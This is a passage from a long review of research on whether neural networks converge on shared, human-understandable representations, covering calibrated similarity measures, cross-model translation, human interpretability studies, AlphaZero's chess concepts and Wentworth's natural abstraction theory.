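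They also work out what the endpoint could be in an idealised world of separate events. A model sees observations of these events and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives each observation a vector so that the dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

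Suppose dogs appear in 2% of moments, dog leads in 1%, and both in 0.2%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.02%. The actual rate is ten times that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 10, or about 2.3. If every event produces one photograph and one caption, any two photographs occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A model of images and a model of text will then learn the same table of dot products.

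In a real example, Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appear near each other in small photographs, and used the counts to work out how similar the colours are. The resulting layout of colours resembled both the layout in language models and a standard map of how people perceive colour.

Real photographs and captions don't correspond one to one. A photograph shows a dog's exact pose, which a caption usually leaves out, and no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that missing information limits how closely two models can match. In their test, models matched more closely when the captions were more detailed.

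### How much of the similarity comes from model size?

Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and Gröger and colleagues showed that both properties raise similarity scores even between unrelated representations. Two layers of pure noise have a CKA of about 0.5 if each has as many neurons as there are inputs, and about 0.67 if one of them is eight times as wide. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions, but it still raises the scores of wide models. Width also raises scores when two representations do share something. In a simple case that Gröger and colleagues analyse, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same, however weak the shared signal is.

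Depth adds to this when researchers report only the best pair of layers, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to choose from and two 80-layer models have 6,400.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffling test from the earlier discussion of chance baselines into a calibrated score:

1. Compare every layer of model A with every layer of model B and keep the highest score, T.
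2. Shuffle the captions in the same way for every layer, repeat the whole search, and again keep the highest score.
3. Do this at least 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

T_cal = max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ))

Suppose a small language model scores 0.60 with a vision model and a large language model scores 0.72. If the thresholds are 0.50 and 0.65, both calibrated scores are 0.2, and the large model's apparent advantage disappears. The method works for any similarity measure, because shuffling leaves the width, depth and distribution of the activations unchanged and breaks only the link between images and captions. In simulations, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for unrelated representations, and the method detected real signals unless they were weak.

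They then repeated the image–text test on 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

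Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence in global similarity largely disappears, while convergence in local neighbourhoods is real. The first conclusion is a little strong for linear CKA, where the correlation is still a moderate 0.45. It also concerns the trend, not the level of similarity. With longer captions, Koepke and colleagues found calibrated CKA scores of up to about 0.82 between vision and language models.

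Agreement about neighbours doesn't extend to distances. A version of CKA that depends only on very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the other way round. Comparisons of video and language models gave similar results, although the trend appeared only with the larger video models.

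Models may share a rough pattern of relations between inputs at both local and global scales, but not the exact similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also tested 204 pairs of models, and measured their alignment at both scales while requiring their similarities to match more and more closely. With a tolerant requirement, about 84–85% of the alignment remained at both scales, and larger vision models generally aligned better. With a very strict one, alignment fell towards zero at both.

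### Larger collections and newer models

Nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items may not be very near. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million image–text pairs. They mainly compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with 10 neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that their filters had missed.

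Agreement between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold, while agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell by at most half over the same range, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the fall. Koepke and colleagues also had a Gemini model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million images. This raised the scores but didn't stop them from falling, so poor captions don't explain the fall either.

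The result depends on the number of neighbours, k. When k was always 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable. The original test also used about 1%, or 10 neighbours out of 1,024. But 1% of a collection of a million is 10,000 neighbours, so the neighbourhoods that still matched after calibration were only loosely local. In a collection of that size, better language models also still matched DINOv2 more closely when k was 10,000, but not when k was 10.

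Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer models. They fitted a line to the 19 language models from the original study and used it to predict the scores of 36 others, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the new models' average, and negative for worse ones. R² was 0.49 when ability was measured by text prediction and 0.30 when it was measured by a test of common sense, so the trend partly continued. For tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. Models that did better on these tests than any in the original study did not match DINOv2 more closely.

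The plateau also appeared in models without instruction training, so that training doesn't explain it. It also appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2 and with two global measures. But DINOv2 and the short Wikipedia captions may each limit the match. Koepke and colleagues did not test stronger vision models together with stronger language models. The newest language models they tested date from 2025, so their results don't cover the much stronger models released since.

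Finally, Koepke and colleagues dropped the one-to-one pairing. They used one dataset with several generated captions for each image and another with several generated images for each caption. As they added captions or images, the score with 10 neighbours fell from about 0.11 or 0.12 to about 0.01. This drop is little evidence about the models, because if one photograph has 11 captions, a caption's nearest neighbours are mostly other captions of the same photograph, while the photograph's neighbours are other photographs. CKA on the same data hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues accept that the drop comes from a flaw in the measure and is not evidence that the models differ.

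The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Part of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. They ranked pairs of images or descriptions by distance within each model, then correlated the rankings between models. The correlation between vision and language models was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions with the most variance, and fell to 0.55 when they kept all directions. Between two vision models, the same change made almost no difference. Longer descriptions helped only up to 100–250 words.

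Other ImageNet figures fit this conclusion less well. Within a single class, where only details differ, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. For the averages of whole classes, the figure was about 84%. If the models disagreed mainly about details, these results should differ more. The search through millions of items remains the best evidence that the two kinds of model arrange details differently.

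### Translating between text models without examples

Convergence may go further among models of a single modality. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies text-embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It proposes that these models share so much structure that a program can learn to translate between their vectors without seeing any passage encoded by both models.

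Their method, vec2vec, gets a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages. It maps both sets into a shared space and back out again. Training has four aims:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones, as judged by a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- A vector mapped into the shared space and back into its own model's space should be unchanged.
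- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also be unchanged.
- Translation should preserve how similar vectors are to one another.

To test a translated vector, they searched for its nearest neighbour among the other model's vectors for 8,192 passages. The nearest neighbour was the right passage 82–100% of the time, depending on the models. Translation added little for pairs among GTE, E5 and Stella, which all descend from BERT and whose vectors already matched almost perfectly without it. But the range is the same without those pairs, and the untranslated vectors of the remaining pairs almost never matched.

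The translations worked much less well on text unlike the training passages, which were search queries and answers from Wikipedia. On medical records, translation from the Granite model to GTE found the right record 8% of the time, and from GTR to E5 only 1%. The shared structure that vec2vec learned was therefore partly specific to one kind of text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for each pair of models.

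Methods that work without pairs can miss a match that exists, so these failures don't prove that the models represent medical records differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested another such method on one speech model and recordings of two speakers reading the same sentences. Comparing the model's vectors directly matched every sentence correctly. The method without pairs ranked an average of 26.5% of the candidates ahead of the correct one.

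Successful translation is still stronger evidence than a similarity score. Vec2vec has no examples of matching passages, so it must match vectors using only the pattern within each set. This works only if the pattern is distinctive enough to identify which vectors correspond. But Jha and colleagues limit their claim to models with the same modality and objective, so their result doesn't show that vision and language models converge.

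### Models of molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested convergence outside everyday images and text by comparing 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of these models take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. The similarity between these two kinds of model was higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. This is less surprising than it sounds because the molecules in the test were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the string already contained most of the relevant information.

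Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors had representations more similar to the best model's, even within families of related models. The similarity measure is closely related to mutual nearest neighbours. In the image–text test, it still showed its trend after Gröger and colleagues' calibration, so model size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Shared training data might explain part of it. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a tree by similarity, training data affected a model's position more than its design did. For example, two versions of the MACE model, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, were far apart in the tree.

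They then tested materials-trained models on molecules unlike any in the training data. The models' errors rose, and nearly all of the models produced representations that contained little information. By global measures, these representations were more alike across models than those of familiar materials. Models can therefore have similar representations because they all miss the same distinctions.

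### Convergence on reality or on the data?

Even clear convergence would not show that models are converging on reality. *Reality and Practice* accepts that representations are becoming more alike, but argues that the Platonic interpretation doesn't follow. The measures compare only relations between inputs, and in the mathematical argument, models converge on a statistic about which observations occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts the shared structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, pointing out that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events because the distribution isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that the table of PMI values represents some of the distribution's statistics, but those statistics still describe only which observations occur together, as *Reality and Practice* objects.

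Suppose news photographs and news articles both feature sharks mainly when a shark has bitten someone. A vision model trained on the photographs and a language model trained on the articles would both associate sharks with injured swimmers, and would score as highly aligned. They would have learned what newspapers publish about sharks rather than how sharks really behave, but the similarity score would be equally high in either case. Huh and colleagues assume an idealised world in which each event produces one observation of each kind, so the data can't be selective in this way.

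*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem from the philosophy of mind, the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when an animal sees a dog and also when it sees a fox at dusk. The state might mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Correlations between states and inputs can't show which meaning is correct, even if another network has a state with the same correlations. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

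The forum essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* points out that the hypothesis also assumes the simple solutions that networks prefer reflect how the world is really divided up, not quirks of the networks' design or data.

One possible reply is that the relations among a model's vectors can be enough to identify which passage each vector represents, as the success of vec2vec shows. But vec2vec matches one model's vectors to another's, and both models learned from text that people wrote. The colour example has a similar limit, because the standard map it used describes human perception, not the physics of light.

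The scientific models provide better evidence because their energy predictions can be checked without relying on other models' predictions. When models with smaller errors also have more similar representations, a reasonable explanation is that they have learned the same things about the materials. However, much of the data comes from simulations rather than measurements of nature. The objection therefore succeeds against any argument based on similarity alone. It doesn't show that models fail to represent reality, but evidence that they represent it has to include accuracy, preferably on cases unlike their training data.

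### What whole-representation scores say about single features

A high similarity score doesn't show that two models share particular features. As the example of rotated dog and car neurons showed, two networks can have a CKA of 1 and identical nearest neighbours without any matching neurons. The score can also be nearly perfect when one model lacks a feature. If two models share 100 independent features of equal variance, and one of them has an extra feature with the same variance, their CKA is 100/√(100 · 101), or about 0.995. If the extra feature is active on only one input in a thousand, as a feature for deception might be, the difference will usually be too small to notice.

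Low scores don't rule out shared features either. In the earlier example of pose and make, a photograph of a car has different neighbours in a vision model and a language model, yet both models might have a clear feature for cars. The score of 0.008 in the largest collection is therefore compatible with many shared features for broad categories, which include many everyday human concepts such as "car" and "dog".

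Identifying single features requires an assumption beyond those typically used to align whole representations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the difference in terms of hidden causes behind the data. Methods that align whole representations typically assume that each model recovers these causes up to some transformation, such as a rotation. Dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders, also assume that only a few causes are active at a time. This extra assumption can single out particular directions, but only if it is true and training finds them. Because whole-representation scores ignore rotations, they can't test the natural abstraction hypothesis's subclaim that the pool of abstractions is discrete.

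## Are the shared features ones that people understand?

Two networks can share features that people don't understand. The faint patterns in the altered cat photographs helped a separately trained network recognise dogs, but people can't see them. Comparing networks with each other therefore can't show whether people understand the shared features, and researchers need separate tests with people.

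These tests measure different kinds of understanding. Someone may be able to predict when a unit will be active without having a word for what it detects. A unit may match a concept that people already have or one that they could learn.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) directly tested whether people can predict which images activate a unit. They drew 767 units from nine image networks and recruited more than 1,900 people online. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

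When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Assuming participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. For every network, people also did better with photographs than with artificial images generated to activate the unit, a type of image that Olah and colleagues had used to study curve detectors.

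The 80% comes from an easy version of the test, in which the two new images were among those in the dataset that activate the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activation, and accuracy fell sharply. With artificial examples, accuracy on harder pairs fell nearly to chance. People therefore learn much less about a unit's ordinary behaviour from its strongest examples than they learn about its extremes.

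The results could be consistent with those of Dravid and colleagues, who found that matched neurons became easier to interpret as vision models grew, though the two seem to conflict. Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random within layers, and most units in a large network have no close counterpart in other networks. Average interpretability could therefore stay flat even if the shared units became easier to interpret. Nobody has checked this for the 767 units.

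In a study of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues measured how often dimensions recurred across models and had people label 1,059 dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. Among the dimensions that recurred most, 80% were labelled "semantic" or "both". The share labelled "visual" was about the same however often a dimension recurred.

A second measure, which doesn't depend on the raters, supports the same conclusion. For the 10% of dimensions that recurred most, 78% of the variation was between object categories, such as dogs and chairs. For the 10% that recurred least, 71% was within categories, such as between two photographs of dogs.

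The raters only had to choose a label, which is easier than predicting how a unit responds to new images. The study found that rare dimensions mattered about as much to a model's similarity structure as common ones. Much of what these networks represent is therefore neither widely shared nor easy for people to recognise.

### Automated descriptions and the random-network control

People can't check all the features in a large dictionary by hand, so researchers often use language models instead. One model reads texts on which a feature is highly active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's score.

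Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, showed that features can get high interpretability scores even when the model has learned nothing from text. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, and the resulting features often scored about as well as those from trained models, across a wide range of model sizes.

A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. Each token enters the network as its own vector, and the later layers scramble this vector without erasing it. An SAE can then find a direction for "Monday", which is easy to describe. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the network learned or uses the feature.

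Heap and colleagues recommend reporting scores for a random network alongside those for the trained one, and measuring how abstract the features are. Gerasimov and colleagues' stability measure does distinguish a trained GPT-2 from a random one, so the control doesn't undermine every result about SAEs.

### Do networks judge similarity as people do?

Another approach is to give people and networks the same task. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million of these human choices, covering 1,854 objects, with choices derived from VGG-16, an image classifier. For the network, they counted an image as the odd one out if the other two had the most similar activations. They then looked for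 a small set of dimensions that would predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16.

Two systems can have the same dimensions and still pick different objects as the odd one out. Suppose a person's weights for "animal" and "green" are 2 and 1 for a frog, 2 and 0 for a dog, and 0 and 2 for a lettuce. The similarity of two objects is the product of their weights on each dimension, added up across dimensions. The frog and dog score 4, the frog and lettuce score 2, and the dog and lettuce score 0, so the lettuce is the odd one out. If a network has the same weights for the lettuce but 1 and 2 for the frog and 1 and 0 for the dog, the frog and dog score 1 and the frog and lettuce score 4, so the dog is the odd one out.

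Raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or VGG-16 judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, while they judged more of the network's to be visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The overall correlation between the similarities for people and for VGG-16 was 0.55.

The dimensions themselves also differed, with correlations of at most 0.80 between matched pairs. One VGG-16 dimension that seemed to represent animals was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some images of animals. If an AI system's goal of protecting animals were defined by this dimension, the system could end up protecting cages. Standard interpretability techniques had made the network's dimensions look consistent with their labels, and only the direct comparison with people revealed the differences.

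In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models, including some that also take images. The 66 dimensions behind these judgements were interpretable and grouped objects much as people do. The researchers conclude that the representations are similar to human ones but not identical. However, the dimensions come from the models' judgements, so they don't show that the models have internal units matching those dimensions.

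The more widely shared dimensions seem closer to human ones. Mahner and colleagues split the dimensions of each of their 162 models into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, and the other half predicted 37%. Chance is 33%, so even the more universal half was only a weak predictor.

### Categories and typical examples in language models

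*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models group items the way people do. The human data came from psychology experiments in the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. For more than 40 models, the researchers clustered the items' vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groupings, the average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the model and 0.55 for the best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

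The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether the vector for "bird" is closer to the one for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that separated the categories best tended to do even worse on typicality.

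The distance between two word vectors is a crude measure of typicality, because a model could store typicality in another form. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead examined the representations that language models form while inferring a concept from context. These representations converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgements well and resembled patterns of brain activity. The weak typicality results may therefore depend partly on where in the model researchers look.

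Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress concepts more than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a set of categories with

L = I(X; C) + β · D

where I(X; C) is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. With 34 equal categories, for example, the first term is log₂ 34, or about 5.1 bits. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But the clustering method, k-means, works by making distances like those in D small, so it has a built-in advantage over categories that people developed for other purposes. The finding about typicality is better evidence of a difference between models and people.

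### Comparing networks with brains

Brain recordings make it possible to compare networks with people without asking for a label or a choice. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity, from eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. They gave more than 200,000 dimensions from image networks two scores:

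- **Universality** is how well the activations of another network predict the dimension (the median over all the other networks in the set).
- **Brain similarity** is how well a person's fMRI responses predict it (the average over the eight people).

Most dimensions scored low on both universality and similarity to the brain, but a small group scored high on both. The correlation between the two scores was 0.61 for networks that differed only in random seed, 0.65 for networks with different architectures and 0.68 for networks trained on different tasks. The scores correlate partly because dimensions along which activations vary a lot tend to score higher on both. After correcting for this, Chen and Bonner found correlations of 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32. When they reduced each network to its five most universal dimensions, its overall similarity to the brain generally didn't fall.

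Chen and Bonner also tested untrained networks, which share some dimensions too because similar random filters respond to the same photographs in similar ways. But these dimensions were much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks, and they mostly reflected simple properties such as broad patterns of light and dark. To test for meaning, Chen and Bonner compared the similarities between photographs with the similarities between their captions. The correlation was 0.37 for the 100 most universal dimensions in a late layer of trained networks and 0.05 for those of untrained networks. Unlike the automated descriptions of SAE features, this test distinguishes trained networks from random ones.

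Similarity to the brain doesn't establish that people understand a feature, because the visual cortex responds to many properties of an image that people never notice or name. The main method also predicts each dimension from a weighted sum of many fMRI measurements, which shows that the brain contains the information but not that a separate unit represents it.

The same limit applies to comparisons between people. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, report that people share most dimensions of visual representation, including many that account for very little of the variation in brain activity. But they found this after aligning different people's responses, so the match can't show which directions are the natural units.

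### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network contains human chess concepts. These ranged from simple concepts, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to broader ones, such as how freely the pieces can move.

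For each concept, the researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the concept's value. They could predict many concepts more accurately from inner layers than from the network's input, so the network must compute information relevant to those concepts. The concepts also developed in a very similar way in a second training run. Early in training, the network's evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important later.

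The predictions were imperfect, though, and McGrath and colleagues point out that the method finds correlations, not causes. It shows that AlphaZero's network has information about king safety, but not that the network has a separate unit for king safety or uses the concept as a human player would.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is stronger than people at chess, so it may have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such concepts and teach them to four leading grandmasters.

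1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and compared the line of play it chose with worse lines that it considered. They looked for a sparse direction in the network's activations that was stronger along the chosen line.
2. They kept a direction only if another network could learn from examples of it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in such positions. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.
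3. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for those directions as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.
4. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

All four improved. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

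| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterward. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated the bishop to its target square. The pawn advance left a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the target square, but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it. This player found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four puzzles for the concept, but in two of the four new ones.

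This is encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn concepts from a network. The grandmasters might have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or through practice alone. Schut and colleagues tested for this with the student network by also training it on unrelated positions, which improved it much less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The concepts were also unusually teachable, since fewer than 2% of the original directions passed both filters, and many of the concepts combined ideas that chess players already know. The study therefore gives little idea of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

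### Did people supply the concepts?

Most of the networks in these studies learned from things that people made or chose. Image classifiers learn from human labels, language models from human text, and nearly all vision models from photographs that people chose to take. If these networks share our concepts, the concepts may have come from this training data. McGrath and colleagues give this objection as a reason to study AlphaZero.

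The objection is strongest for language models. In the study by Shani and colleagues, Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn only from which words occur near one another, matched the human categories about as well as many modern language models did. So the categories are easy to recover from how people use words. People may use words that way because birds really have a lot in common, but a model trained on text can't show whether the categories come from the world or from us. Du and colleagues' results have the same problem.

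Training networks on unlabeled photographs removes one human influence. Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on different tasks, including some that learned without labels by working out how an image had been rotated or by solving jigsaw puzzles. These networks still shared dimensions with networks trained on labels, so labels can't explain all of the agreement. The networks had all learned from the same photographs, but in a preliminary analysis Chen and Bonner also compared networks trained on different collections, such as faces and places, and again found strongly shared dimensions. All of these collections still reflect people's choices about what to photograph and how to frame it.

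People also choose the tasks that networks are trained on. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the fewest. Universality means agreement with the other models in the study, so this result may partly reflect how many of those models also learned to recognise objects. The researchers acknowledge that their collection favours models suited to tasks that people find useful.

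Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (the correlation was 0.74). Macaques don't learn from captions or labels, so this weakens the idea that universal dimensions are only a product of human words. But macaques and humans have closely related visual systems, so the result is less informative about whether a very different kind of mind would have the same dimensions.

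AlphaZero is the best evidence against the objection because it was trained without human games or labels. People still invented chess, set the goal of winning and chose which concepts to look for, but none of this built king safety into the network. The most likely explanation is that tracking king safety helps any player win. This supports the view that systems with the same environment and goal come to share concepts, but it isn't evidence that systems with different goals would.

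The models of molecules and materials also learned from data that wasn't about human behaviour, and the more accurate ones had more similar representations. This weakens the objection as an explanation for why networks agree. But the study didn't test whether people could recognise the features these models share, so it doesn't show that the models have human concepts.

### Should "tree" and "justice" fare alike?

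The objection probably matters more for some concepts than for others. Trees are common and resemble one another, and knowing that something is a tree helps predict its height, its hardness and what happens when someone cuts it down. A system that has to deal with trees therefore has good reason to develop the concept, whatever its history. "Justice" depends much more on human instincts, institutions and culture. Some parts of it, such as returning favours and punishing cheats, might be useful to any group of agents that interact repeatedly. Other parts may be peculiar to humans or to one society, and people disagree about what is just.

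If so, a system that learned without human data should be more likely to share our concept of a tree than our concept of justice. Language models may show the opposite pattern. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated 4,442 concepts on properties such as emotion, sensory experience and movement. Both models' ratings closely matched people's on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, but matched less well on those that are. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's, apparently helped by its training on images, and some of the improvement extended to touch.

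A language model may therefore match people more closely on "justice", which people learn about largely through language, than on how a tree looks and feels. That would be poor evidence that justice is a natural concept, because the model learned it from human text. These models are also older, and newer ones trained on more images may have a smaller gap.

The other comparisons can't settle the matter, because they mostly used concrete things. The odd-one-out studies used objects that people can photograph, and the examples from the 1970s experiments include furniture, fruit, birds and clothing. AlphaZero's concepts are about chess, so they don't help compare concepts like trees with concepts like justice. The evidence that networks share human concepts without having learned them from human language therefore comes mainly from visible objects and chess. For concepts like justice, the evidence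 comes almost entirely from models trained on human writing.

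## What does the theory of natural abstractions say, and what would test it?

Wentworth's work on natural abstractions starts from the physical world. He asks which facts about a system help predict what happens far away or much later. If only a few do, any mind that has to make such predictions will need those few, whatever data it learned from.

Wentworth's simplest example is a gas in a sealed box, with the molecules treated as balls that bounce off one another and the walls without losing energy. Each collision magnifies any error in the estimate of a ball's position or direction. If the error grows tenfold each time, someone who knows the starting positions to ten decimal places knows almost nothing about where the balls are after ten collisions each. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so those three numbers are all that anyone can use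 to predict the gas much later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 and shares the hope behind it. He points out that even a mind far more intelligent than a physicist could do no better without simulating every molecule exactly.

The hope is that concepts such as "tree" resemble energy in this respect. In April 2021, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three subclaims and proposed a kind of experiment to test each.

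| Subclaim | Content | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away | Simulate something realistic in detail and measure whether the information that reaches distant parts fits into a few numbers |
| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Check whether people recognise the summaries that come out of such a simulation |
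| Convergence | Many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries | Train networks in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them |

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner divided the claim about agreement between minds more finely, into the four subclaims given in the first section, including discreteness.

The convergence experiment differs from the network comparisons in earlier sections because the researchers would know the right answer in advance. To find that answer for realistic systems, Wentworth wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard format. Researchers could run it on simulations, use the output to check what trained networks had learned, and then apply it to the real world to see whether it returned abstractions such as trees.

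The obvious way to build one takes far too much computation. Finding out which features of a system X matter to a distant system Y requires knowing how the probabilities for Y depend on X, which means summing over every possible state of everything in between. Just 100 particles with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Shortcuts exist for simple arrangements such as a chain, but not in general. Most of the mathematics that followed was an attempt to find the summaries without doing this sum, and the planned experiments were on hold in the meantime.

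### The Telephone Theorem

Over a long enough chain, information disappears unless every step preserves it almost perfectly. In the game of Telephone, for example, players whisper a message from one to the next. If the message is "dish" or "fish" and each player mishears one as the other 10% of the time, the word is right about 55% of the time after ten players and barely above chance (50%) after 50. But it still has four letters, because every player passes on the length correctly.

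Wentworth's Telephone Theorem makes this precise for any chain of variables M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … in which each depends only on the one before. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, or how much one reveals about the other, can never rise as n grows. It can't fall below zero either, so it must settle at some limit. Near the limit, each step loses almost nothing. Wentworth showed that a step loses nothing at all only if there are functions f and g such that

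f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and this common value contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. He calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. In the game, f and g both count letters.

The theorem applies well beyond games because physical influence has to pass through whatever lies between cause and effect. For example, a toaster's heat reaches someone measuring it from across the room through many layers of air, each of which affects only the next. The theorem also makes abstractions easier to find, at least in principle, because an algorithm can look for constraints between neighbouring layers without computing probabilities over long distances.

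A constraint may also hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of typical size σ in each cut. No single string preserves the original length. But the number of strings doubles each time, so the errors in each new layer average out better than those in the last. Successive layers add σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the variance of the average length, for a total of σ². Even after infinitely many layers, the average is as good as one direct measurement of the original with typical error σ.

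The theorem doesn't show that only a little information survives. If every player writes the message down and copies it without mistakes, the whole message survives, however long it is. Abstractability requires that the world mostly doesn't preserve information this way.

### Information that appears in many places

The strings preserve a length because many of them carry it. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines an abstraction as information that is repeated in this way. For example, someone who measures the motion of any small patch of metal on a spinning gear can work out how fast the whole gear turns, and then predict the motion of every other patch. They can't learn anything about a distant patch from the jitter of one atom.

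To define redundant information exactly, he uses a procedure called resampling:

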